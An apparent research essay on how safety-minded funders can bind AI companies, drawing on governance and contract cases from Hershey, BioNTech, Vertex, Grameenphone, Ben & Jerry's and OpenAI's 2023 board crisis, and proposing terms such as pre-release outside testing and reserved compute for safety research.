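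In July 2002 the trustees themselves decided to sell. More than half of the trust's $5.4 billion was in Hershey stock, so a bad decade for the company could have hurt the school. Local people protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, sued to protect the community and won a temporary injunction. The trustees called off the sale in September, when Hershey was about to sign a $12.5 billion deal with the chewing gum maker Wrigley, according to Just Food.

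The trust's controlling votes protect Hershey only from buyers whom the trustees reject. In 2002 the trust itself wanted to sell, and an official who owned no shares stopped the sale. Afterwards the trust promised the attorney general that it would not sell control without a court's approval. When the snack company Mondelez bid $23 billion for Hershey in 2016, Fortune (2016) pointed out that no sale was possible without the trust.

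Klick and Sitkoff think the attorney general did harm. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. After allowing for other influences on the price, Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. This figure excludes any benefit to the town from keeping the company and its jobs, so it does not show whether the public gained, but it gives some idea of how much money a guardian may have to turn down.

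### Fried and Reiter's objection

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), argues that the controllers of Hershey and Novo Nordisk want profits, much as outside investors do, so the two companies reveal little about AI companies. The Hershey trustees have a duty to keep cash flowing to the school their trust supports. The Novo Nordisk Foundation meets the first of its four objectives, providing a stable basis for the company's business, just by keeping control. The other three involve paying for research, hospitals and humanitarian work, so the foundation needs dividends.

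Fried and Reiter mainly argue that OpenAI's investors should take no comfort from the Hershey or Novo Nordisk cases. Safety funders should take little comfort either. An AI guardian may have to give up a profitable product because it is dangerous, and neither case shows that a guardian can make a company sacrifice profit for a mission over its investors' objections.

In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg (2026) similarly distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income from those it controls to keep them to a mission. They want stronger legal safeguards against outside investors for the second group, which suggests that they too think control for a mission is harder to maintain.

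The objection is largely right, but a controller that wants money may also want caution. Klick and Sitkoff recount that Milton Hershey's successor worried that swings in cocoa prices would hurt the school's income. During the boom after the Second World War, he rationed the company's products instead of expanding to meet demand, and built 16 silos to store 64 million pounds of cocoa beans. The company apparently gave up growth for safety because of the school's needs, without any vote. But he was protecting the school's own money, whereas an AI guardian would be protecting people with no stake in the company.

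The objection applies only partly to Reuters. Its trustees guard editorial independence, have no share in the profits and face outside investors who do. But independence is also much of what Reuters sells. A bank that trades on its news wants the news to be accurate, so pursuing the mission usually helps profits. An AI lab's customers also want reliable models, but they may not pay for a six-month delay that mostly protects other people.

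Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, avoids the objection in a different way. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns all of the company. Baker (2005), in *Mozilla Foundation and Corporation*, explained that the company satisfies its only shareholder by promoting the public benefit rather than maximising revenue. It earns money to support the wider Mozilla project.

The Mozilla Foundation's mission can conflict with profit, but its company has no outside investors to object, so Mozilla is a poor test of whether a guardian can overrule investors. Full ownership doesn't remove commercial pressure, since Mozilla has long earned most of its revenue from search engines, mainly Google. A frontier lab that needs tens of billions of dollars could copy this structure only if its own revenue paid for its growth.

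The four companies differ much more in what their guardians changed than in how long the guardians' rights have lasted.

| Company | Has the right survived? | Clearest decision it changed | Did the mission override profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Yes, with weaker powers since 2008 | Murdoch cut his stake | Possibly, in the funding of news |
| Novo Nordisk | Yes | Seven directors left | No sign of it |
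| Hershey | Yes | The cocoa silos, less directly | No, the aim was steady income |
| Mozilla | Yes | None identified | Unclear, with no investors to overrule |

The table includes only companies whose special rights lasted long enough to become well known, so it can't be used to estimate how often such rights fail. It does show that a guardian can keep a right for decades in a company that outside investors are willing to fund. There is much less evidence that such a right can make the company give up a large profit for the public's benefit.

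### Limiting the guardian's power to consent

At Reuters in 2007 and Hershey in 2002, the guardians themselves agreed to give up their control. A funder who worries only about hostile investors will miss this risk. The terms should make it hard for a guardian to waive its most important rights, especially when a buyer offers a lot of money and wants an answer within days.

For example, the certificate could require four-fifths of the trustees to approve any sale of control or any permanent weakening of the golden share. It could also require them to publish their reasons and wait 60 days before the decision takes effect, so that staff or rival bidders could offer an alternative. The delay should not apply to ordinary consents, or the lab might miss financing it needs.

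The opposite danger is a guardian that can never adapt. If Reuters' trustees had been unable to approve any large shareholder, they might have kept their principles while the news agency ran out of money. A high threshold with a public delay allows such a rescue but requires the guardians to explain why they need it.

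## Attaching contract rights to the money

A funder that wants only a few specific things from a team can ask for a contract that requires the team to do them, such as carrying out named research or letting an outside laboratory test a product. The team keeps control of its business, and the funder does not have to be ready to oversee a whole company, as a guardian with a veto or a controlling vote does.

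A contract right does not shrink when the team issues new shares, and the funder can sue over a breach without proving that its money carried conditions, as Musk tried to do. But the funder gives up any say over matters the contract doesn't cover.

### The main terms

The contract first has to specify what work the team must do and how much effort it must make. Lawyers often write "commercially reasonable efforts", which is difficult to enforce because a company can usually find a commercial reason for doing less. A required number of staff or a deadline is easier to check.

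The contract also has to cover what happens if the team stops the work. A licence that takes effect on breach lets the funder, or a developer it chooses, continue the work with the team's technology. The team grants the licence at the start, so the funder does not have to negotiate one after relations have broken down. A funder that has bought shares can also ask for the right to sell them back to the company after a breach.

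Audit rights let an independent accountant check how the team spent the money. Publication rights make results available to people outside the deal, who may notice problems the funder missed.

Finally, the contract should bind anyone who buys the company. If someone buys all of a company's shares, its contracts normally continue, but the new owner might move the staff and technology to another subsidiary and leave the contract binding only an empty company. The duties should therefore extend to affiliates and to anyone who takes over the funded work. For example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's wrote protections for its social mission into its merger contract with Unilever.

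### The Gates Foundation and BioNTech

In August 2019 the Gates Foundation agreed to buy about 3 million shares in BioNTech, a German biotechnology company that worked mainly on cancer, for $55 million. BioNTech's *Amendment No. 1 to Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2019), a draft prospectus for its US stock market listing, summarises the terms. The money was for HIV and tuberculosis products, and about a third would help expand BioNTech's facilities for infectious disease work. The foundation could start up to three more projects within five years, on diseases from an agreed list. It might add up to $45 million in grants, so BioNTech (2019) announced a collaboration worth up to $100 million.

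BioNTech had to keep accepting the foundation's money for HIV and tuberculosis work until early human trials produced specified results. Without this term, a company that no longer needs its funder could end the relationship by refusing further money. If BioNTech then chose not to continue, it had to manufacture any product itself until the two sides found a new partner, and transfer the technology to that partner.

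BioNTech also had to publish the results and aim for products that people in developing countries could afford, though it never had to charge less than its full manufacturing cost. It kept the right to sell the products in rich countries.

If BioNTech seriously breached these duties and did not fix the breach in time, the foundation could make it either buy back the shares or find another buyer, at the original price or the market value, whichever was higher. BioNTech could pay dividends only if its cash reserves exceeded what the foundation had paid, which made it more likely to have the money for a buyback. A breach or insolvency would also activate a free, permanent licence to use the projects' technology for the benefit of people in developing countries.

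The buy-back right is a weaker threat than it looks. The foundation paid about $18.10 a share, so a buy-back would cost BioNTech roughly the following at three hypothetical share prices:

| Share price at the time of the breach | BioNTech pays | Value of the shares it gets back | Net cost to BioNTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $55 million | $30 million | $25 million |
| $18.10 | $55 million | $55 million | None |
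| $100 | $304 million | $304 million | None |

The right protects the foundation's money if BioNTech does badly. If BioNTech does well, the shares it buys back are worth what it pays for them, and the foundation could have sold them on the stock market for the same price. The licence is a better remedy against a successful company because the technology it covers has probably become more valuable.

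A few months after the deal, COVID-19 appeared. BioNTech developed a vaccine with the US drug company Pfizer, and made a net profit of €9.4 billion in 2022. As a shareholder, the foundation could gain from a rise in the share price, but its contract gave it no claim on the vaccine revenue. BioNTech's duties under the contract applied to HIV, tuberculosis and any extra projects the foundation started, not to products BioNTech developed alone or with other companies. Even the licence covered only technology used in the foundation's projects.

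The foundation wanted HIV and tuberculosis products, so the narrow scope was not necessarily a mistake. But it helped pay for general capacity and acquired rights over only part of what that capacity might produce. It could have asked BioNTech to supply poor countries affordably with any infectious disease vaccine that used the same technology. BioNTech might well have refused, because it had already given Pfizer an exclusive worldwide licence for influenza vaccines, and a charity's claim on the same technology would have made such licences harder to sell.

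The foundation has continued to pay for specific projects. It committed $24.3 million to tuberculosis vaccines in November 2023 (Gates Foundation, *BioNTech SE*, 2023) and $24.9 million to an HIV vaccine in January 2026 (Gates Foundation, *BioNTech SE*, 2026). BioNTech's *Annual Report 2025* still lists both diseases in the company's pipeline.

Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that BioNTech had almost finished withdrawing from infectious disease to concentrate on cancer, which may be the first hard test of the contract. It is unclear what will happen to the work the foundation funds. BioNTech has €16.8 billion in cash, so the duty to buy back any shares the foundation still holds would probably not affect its decision, even if they cost several times the original $55 million. But the duty to hand the technology to another developer could allow the work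 to continue.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a US charity, wanted drugs that correct the faulty protein behind the disease. Its drug development arm began funding Aurora Biosciences in 1998, according to a later agreement with Vertex, the drug company that bought Aurora in 2001. The project continued after the takeover, and Vertex and the charity signed a new contract in 2004. Vertex's *Form 10-Q/A (Amendment No. 1)* (2011) reproduces that contract with some figures removed.

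The charity agreed to pay about $21 million over 2004 and 2005. Vertex would explore two kinds of drug, called potentiators and correctors, and then put most of its effort into one. A joint committee oversaw the research. Each side had one vote, but Vertex had the final say in most deadlocks. But if the two sides disagreed about whether a compound met the criteria for further development, three outside experts made the final decision.

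The charity had a more powerful right over the choice between potentiators and correctors. It could ask Vertex to switch, and if Vertex refused, the contract would end and the charity would receive an exclusive worldwide licence to develop drugs of the kind it preferred. Both sides agreed on potentiators in 2005, and the chosen compound, VX-770, later became the drug Kalydeco.

If Vertex stopped reasonable work on either approach for more than 180 days in a row after the funded research ended, the charity could claim an exclusive licence to continue the work. Vertex could prevent this by starting serious work on another compound within 30 days of a warning. The right lasted only until a finished drug existed, so it protected the charity if Vertex abandoned the work but gave it no influence over a successful drug.

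Under a 2006 amendment, the charity came unusually close to paying Vertex to change its plans. Vertex had prepared an ordinary development plan for VX-770 and a faster one. The charity agreed to contribute $13.3 million to the faster plan, but no more than half of what Vertex spent above the ordinary budget. If the ordinary plan cost $40 million and Vertex spent $60 million, for example, the charity would pay at most $10 million. Vertex wrote the ordinary plan, so it could in principle have made that plan look slower than it really was. Even so, a safety funder could use the same formula to avoid paying for tests that an AI team would have run anyway.

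The charity had much less say over prices. The contract gave Vertex exclusive rights to market, sell and distribute the drugs. It required Vertex to make reasonable efforts to launch them in major North American and European markets, but the marketing terms set no limit on the price and gave the charity no right to be consulted about it.

Instead, the charity received royalties, starting at 4% of sales. At that rate, $1 billion of sales would bring it $40 million, but if Vertex halved the price and sold the same quantity, it would get $20 million. The royalty gave a patients' organisation a financial reason to prefer high prices, whatever its staff thought of them.

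In 2014 the foundation sold its royalties for $3.3 billion. The contract allowed a sale as long as the foundation first gave Vertex 60 days to negotiate for the royalties. The money could pay for a great deal of research, but the sale gave the foundation no power over what patients or insurers paid. Offering to give up the royalties in exchange for a lower drug price would also have achieved little, because a company that saves a 4% royalty can cut its price by only about 4% without losing money.

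The charity's best chance to limit prices was in 2004, when Vertex wanted the charity's money and no drug existed. A strict cap might have driven Vertex away, because the original contract required Vertex to pay for the human trials. The charity could have asked Vertex to agree to something milder, such as consulting it before setting a price or supplying uninsured patients. The contract still achieved its main aim of getting people with cystic fibrosis a drug that treats the underlying fault.

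### Grameen Telecom and Telenor

In 1996 Telenor, Norway's state telephone company, and Grameen Telecom, an affiliate of the microcredit lender Grameen Bank, partnered to start a mobile network in Bangladesh. Muhammad Yunus, Grameen Bank's founder, wanted the new company, Grameenphone, to become a social business that reinvested its profits.

The Daily Star's *Suspend licence; not GP operation* describes the non-binding memorandum of understanding that the partners signed that November. Telenor would start with 51% of the shares and was supposed to reduce its stake to below 35% after six years of operation. Grameen Telecom would have the right of first refusal over the shares Telenor sold.

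IFC's project record, *Grameen Phone Bangladesh Ltd* (1997), lists Telenor with 51% and Grameen Telecom with 35%. According to *Nobel winner at war with Norway partner* (Prasso, 2006), Telenor raised its stake to 62% in 2004 by buying out one smaller partner and most of another's stake. Grameen was short of cash and could afford only another 3%.

When Yunus went to Oslo in December 2006 to receive the Nobel Peace Prize, he said Telenor had agreed to hand over majority ownership within six years. Telenor's chief executive, Jon Fredrik Baksaas, replied that the company had never committed to reducing its share. He dismissed the 1996 text as only a statement of intent, according to Business Recorder's *Telenor aims to list Bangladesh phone unit on Dhaka exchange*. Yunus complained in The Daily Star's *Grameen Telecom won't pay for Telenor wrongs* that Grameen had "relied on the words of the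 agreement".

Grameen officials said Telenor's previous chief executive had made the original pledge. By 2006 he had left, and Telenor had sold some of its own shares to outside investors, who had no reason to give up a profitable subsidiary. Telenor also argued that it had not yet recovered its investment and that its bargaining power with suppliers had helped make Grameenphone profitable.

Telenor and Grameen also had a binding shareholder agreement. The Daily Star's *Telenor warns Yunus over shareholder deal* reported that Telenor denied the two sides had ever agreed on a sale and pointed out that the agreement sent disputes to Swedish courts. Grameen hired an arbitration lawyer in Sweden, who was expensive and could not promise a win. Yunus eventually called a lawsuit a "remote possibility".

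Even a binding right of first refusal would not have been enough. It lets its holder match an outside offer once the owner has decided to sell, but Telenor did not want to sell. Grameen needed a call option, which would have let it buy a fixed number of shares on a fixed date even if Telenor objected.

The option would also have needed a price formula. According to Telenor, one of its purchases from the smaller partners valued Grameenphone at $216 million, so 13% would have cost about $28 million. When Grameen Telecom later tried to buy 13% to gain a majority, it offered $427 million, roughly 15 times as much, and Telenor refused.

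The owners eventually put the dispute aside and committed to a stock market listing, according to The Financial Express' *GP owners set aside ownership row*. Telenor had argued, correctly, that a listing would bring in more Bangladeshi owners, but the listing did not require Telenor to give up control. In April 2024 it still held 55.8% of the company, against Grameen Telecom's 34.2%, according to The Daily Observer's *Telenor has no plans to exit BD or merge GP with others* (2024).

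### Choosing a scope and a remedy

BioNTech's contract with the Gates Foundation did not cover the company's most profitable product because the contract applied only to the diseases it listed. AI funders should expect similar gaps. A 2019 contract about chatbots, for example, might not have covered agents that write software and operate computers. It is safer to define the covered systems by what they can do, or to include every model above a certain capability, than to name a product.

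Before signing, the funder should work out what each remedy would cost the team if the team were a hundred times larger. A fixed penalty of $10 million would have equalled about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while a penalty of 1% of quarterly revenue would have been $168 million. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the harm, so the contract should explain why the harm would grow with the company.

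A licence that takes effect when the team breaches its contract worked well on paper for both medical charities, which wanted more people to make the drugs, but it could be dangerous in AI. If a team skipped a safety test and the safety funder received the frontier model's weights as a result, the funder would have to protect them from theft, and passing them to another developer might make matters worse. The licence should cover evaluation tools, monitoring software and safety research, but not the weights.

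The best remedy before a release is a court order to delay it. In the contract, the team can agree that money would not repair the harm and that the funder may ask for such an order. A judge could still refuse, but the funder would have a much better argument than if it had only a claim for damages.

### Three terms for an AI team

DeepMind's agreement with Google over its ethics board was an AI contract on a specific subject, but it would take effect only when AGI arrived. Open Philanthropy's announcement of its OpenAI grant describes a partnership and a board seat, but no duties like those the medical charities obtained. The terms below are illustrations adapted from the Vertex and BioNTech contracts, and no AI team is known to have signed them in this form.

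| Term | What an outsider could check | What would remain a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | When the evaluator received the final model | Whether the model is safe enough |
| Access for evaluators | Who had access, to what, and how quickly staff answered | Whether staff volunteered bad news |
| A fixed share of computing for safety | Chip-hours used by listed projects | Whether a project really improves safety |

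Vertex's contract is a useful model for outside testing. The charity could have promising compounds tested, at its own expense, by an independent laboratory that both sides accepted, and the laboratory reported its results directly to the charity. If standard tests were worse than Vertex's own, Vertex had to lend the laboratory its methods in confidence. But Vertex chose which compounds to send, and an AI team with the same freedom might submit a more cautious version of its model than the one it planned to sell.

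An AI contract could bar the team from giving anyone outside the company access to a covered model until 30 days after a named evaluator has received the version planned for release. The evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the released model's. If the team changed the weights during testing, other than for a small security fix, the 30 days would start again.

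Whether the team waited is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the team should release the model. A funder could also require the model to pass tests for particular dangers, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, although these tests go out of date quickly. It may be more practical to require the team's board to read the results and publish its reasons for going ahead. The contract also has to define which models it covers. A threshold based on computing power is simple, but it will miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. A definition that covers any model scoring higher than the team's last release on an agreed set of tests is less likely to become outdated. The funder should decide whether the clause also covers models that the team uses only internally, since those can do harm without being released.

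The contract could give six named evaluators access for the whole year to the model without its safety filters, to records of its training and to the staff who built it. The team would have to answer their questions within five working days. A right to "reasonable access" would be almost useless, because the team would decide what is reasonable. Vertex protected its chemical structures by showing them only to a few scientific advisers who had promised secrecy. An AI team could protect its most sensitive material the same way without keeping evaluators out altogether.

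The evaluators should also be able to publish. Under the Vertex contract, each side could comment on the other's draft and ask for a limited delay to file a patent. If they still disagreed about whether publication would cause commercial harm, the side that had produced the information could publish it, provided it didn't reveal the other's secrets. An AI team might get 30 days to remove security details from the evaluators' draft, and an outside referee would settle any dispute over what counts as a security detail.

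A contract that promises safety research a fixed share of computing needs to specify the total that the share applies to. OpenAI's 2023 promise to alignment research covered only the computing power it had secured by that date. Suppose a team with 10,000 chips promises 20% of them to safety. If it keeps supplying those 2,000 chips while its total grows to 200,000, safety research gets 1%. The contract should therefore apply the percentage to all the chip-hours used for research and training each quarter, and count newer chips at a higher rate because they do more work per hour.

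It must also count the computing that researchers actually used. A safety project allotted 20% of the chips may get very little computing if product teams can interrupt its work before every launch. An accountant can check actual use from the logs, much as the cystic fibrosis charity could audit how many scientists worked on its project.

The accountant cannot easily decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions may make it safer, but it also makes a better product, so a team could reach 20% by relabelling work it would do anyway. Vertex's contract dealt with a similar problem by listing which activities counted as research time and excluding general administration. An AI contract could list eligible projects and let a small panel, half chosen by the funder, approve additions. The parties would still argue about some doubtful cases, but far less than they would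 over a promise to spend "substantial resources" on safety.

The funder should also plan for the possibility that it closes or fails to act, because normally only a party to a contract can enforce it. The Vertex contract generally barred either side from transferring its rights without the other's consent. A safety funder should negotiate advance permission to transfer the contract to another nonprofit, and name a guardian that may enforce it if the funder does nothing within 30 days of a breach.

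## Using the power: Ben and Jerry's in 2021 and OpenAI in 2023

Formal power matters most when a company's owners or managers resist it. Two boards have publicly used such power against a successful company. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, tried to end its sales in Israeli-controlled territories against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman. Both boards lost, and nearly all the directors involved have since left.

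### The terms of the 2000 sale

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on public issues. After listing the company in 1984, they kept control through shares with extra votes. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a large consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000.

Fried and Reiter describe the terms Unilever accepted to win the deal. The new board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected one another by majority vote. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of them asked it to, so the group could renew itself indefinitely.

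The board's authority was much narrower than an ordinary board's:

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Finance, operations and anything the agreement did not mention | Unilever |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| The social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block anything it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity |
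| Charitable donations | The board chose the recipients, and the company had to keep giving for at least ten years |

Unilever therefore controlled the money and, through the chief executive, the staff, while the board controlled what the brand stood for. Many decisions, such as closing a factory or licensing the trademark, fall within both areas of control. The documents also left room to argue about the mission, which could evolve, but only in ways consistent with the company's historical mission. The articles of incorporation called the mission progressive but "nonpartisan".

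Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, thought the board's permanence set the deal apart from other purchases of socially responsible businesses. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said. The remark appears in the Ben & Jerry's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief the independent directors filed in a later lawsuit.

### The factory that stayed open

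In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the company's factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board concluded that this would devastate the local economy and conflict with the social mission. It objected, and Unilever kept the factory open.

If this account is right, it describes a clear case of steering. But it comes from the board's own complaint in a 2022 lawsuit, and Unilever may have had other reasons. The account is still more specific than anything public about Karnofsky's influence at OpenAI.

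The directors also say they resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. They kept these disputes private for two decades, although they sometimes considered suing. Unilever probably had little reason to refuse, since one factory or recipe hardly mattered to a group of its size and a public fight with an activist brand would have been awkward.

### Sales in Israeli-controlled territories

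Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. His licence covered Israel and territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. From about 2014, activists pressed Ben & Jerry's board to stop sales in those territories. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a California research institute and had been on the board since 2008, became its chair in 2018 and took a growing interest in the issue.

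In July 2020 the board told management to make a plan to stop selling in Israeli settlements there. Ben & Jerry's and Zinger amended the licence that October so that it covered only Israel, but he kept selling in the territories. According to Fried and Reiter, he had little choice, because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers based on where they live. The board would therefore have found it very hard to leave the settlements without leaving Israel.

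On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a line saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this, but it did not control the company's website, so it sent its own statement to NBC News.

The announcement hurt Unilever. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, Zinger sued, and customers filed class actions in Israel. Fried and Reiter also say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value very quickly. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

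Neither figure isolates the effect of the ice cream decision. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline of the news article that Fried and Reiter cite for the $10 billion blames rising commodity prices. They also note that Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022. The Reuters headline they cite links his retirement to a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed bid for the consumer business of the drug company GSK, and to the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales are firmer evidence of harm.

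In June 2022 Unilever got around the board by settling Zinger's lawsuit. It transferred to him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. As an owner rather than a licensee, he no longer needed Ben & Jerry's consent to keep selling the ice cream. The board's announcement had given Unilever more than 17 months to act before the licence ended, and Unilever reached the settlement in 11.

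### Lawsuits, a spin-off and a term limit

Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. The board argued that Unilever had given up control of a brand that the board was supposed to protect, but the sale had already closed.

The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority over the social mission and to give $5 million to human rights groups chosen by Mittal, though it could reject a group on reasonable grounds. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or directly benefiting those farmers. The directors obtained money for causes they supported, but Zinger kept the business.

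The settlement soon caused new disputes. Mittal chose two organisations that support boycotting Israel, and Unilever refused to consent. In March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had blocked their statements about the war in Gaza. They later alleged that the company had also suppressed planned criticism of Donald Trump and forced out a chief executive, David Stever, who supported their activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said Stever had resigned. In June 2025 it also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

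Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which immediately removed Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining three independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that only two directors remained, both linked to Magnum or Unilever.

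The directors called this a purge, while Unilever called it a lawful application of the governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Soiefer had said that Unilever could not wait the directors out, but Magnum added term limits to the bylaws.

The courts have given the former directors little help so far. On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He ruled that the merger agreement did not allow the independent directors or the foundation to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right over payments they say Unilever missed.

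The judge acknowledged that the limits on suing were "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Fried and Reiter point out that the agreement entitles Ben & Jerry's to a court order against a breach. But the parent company chooses Ben & Jerry's chief executive, who is very unlikely to sue it.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its foundation. Cohen said the appointments were improper and undermined the mission's independence (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

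The dispute has also become personal. Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). In September Magnum accused her of abusive and discriminatory conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). A guardian who fights a large company should expect the company to examine the guardian's record.

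### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's directors had far more power in 2023 than Ben & Jerry's directors ever had. They controlled the whole for-profit company, including its staff and budget, and their only legal duty was apparently to pursue the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI had warned investors in writing that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

By November the board had shrunk from nine members to six, so four votes were enough to remove Altman. The three outside directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, needed the vote of one of the three directors who worked for OpenAI, and Sutskever joined them.

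Filling one of the three vacancies would not have saved Altman, because four votes are also a majority of seven. Two new directors who supported him would have raised the requirement to five. The vacancies therefore gave the outsiders a chance to remove him that might not have lasted. But the outsiders had no spare votes, so one change of mind before the meeting would have kept Altman in his job.

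### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman on a video call that it was dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman, the board's chair, was not on the call and resigned in protest soon afterwards. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples.

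Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, heard the news minutes before the public did. It announced that it remained committed to OpenAI and Murati, but privately pressed the board to bring Altman back. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return.

OpenAI's senior managers also negotiated with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. The director may well have been right about the law, but the answer gave employees no reason to think their jobs were safe when they were about to choose between the board and Altman.

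On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. The board told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, together with colleagues.

About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter on Monday saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

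Even without Sutskever, three directors held a majority of the four remaining seats, and no investor had the votes to remove them. But they would soon have been running a company with about 70 employees. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and two new directors joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board the following March.

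Former directors testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports, and their evidence included Toner's account of learning about ChatGPT's launch from social media. This testimony supports the reason the board gave in 2023. But the jury never ruled on whether the directors were right, and the evidence came two and a half years after the staff had made up their minds.

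### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because investors cannot vote them out and nothing rewards them for advancing the mission or penalises them for damaging it. They say the guardians at both companies caused "double trouble" by harming or endangering investors and achieving the opposite of their own aims.

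The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end certain sales but made them permanent instead. OpenAI's directors wanted to replace their chief executive with someone more trustworthy, but he kept his job and most of the directors lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, who reportedly cared more than most about safety, later left to found competing companies. Fried and Reiter therefore think OpenAI may have become less safe.

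They doubt that ordinary directors, accountable to people with money at stake, would have caused either crisis. They expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, and think any new guardians will probably come with a clause like Anthropic's that lets investors remove them. They also argue that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society little good, because other companies would rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies gave up.

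Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. His involvement is a reason to check the argument carefully, but most of the events he relies on are public.

Fried and Reiter's argument is stronger on the guardians' aims than on investors. Unilever bore costs, but nobody has separated them from its other problems. OpenAI's investors came close to losing everything, but the company survived and kept growing. The argument about departures is also weaker. Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or accelerated Sutskever's and Murati's exits. Both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they might have left eventually without the crisis.

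### How far two cases can carry the argument

Two failures are too few to show how often guardians fail. The Ben & Jerry's board worked for about 21 years before its public breakdown, and OpenAI's board had worked alongside outside investors for less than five years before its own. Together they average one breakdown for every 13 years of operation. If breakdowns happen at random and at a steady rate, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every five years to one a century.

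The count also depends on which companies qualify. Fried and Reiter found only three whose guardians were sharply at odds with investors from the start, the third being Anthropic. Reuters' trustees have never had a comparable crisis. It is reasonable to leave them out because their powers are narrower and their mission rarely conflicts with profit, but including them would make guardians look considerably safer.

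The directors' motives matter because guardians can defeat their own aim only if they had that aim. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to Altman's dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). But according to press reports at the time, directors feared that he was turning research into products too quickly. He had also reportedly clashed with Toner over her paper criticising OpenAI's approach to safety and praising Anthropic's.

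These explanations can all be partly true, because a director who stops trusting the chief executive also loses confidence in what the board hears about safety. The dispute over motives weakens the claim that the directors damaged safety while trying to protect it, but whatever their motives, the board failed to replace him.

Fried and Reiter suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the Ben & Jerry's directors than succeeding. The directors may instead have mainly wanted to distance the brand from the territories. If so, they could claim partial success, because Zinger did not receive the English-language trademarks. That success would be modest, since the same ice cream is still on sale in the territories.

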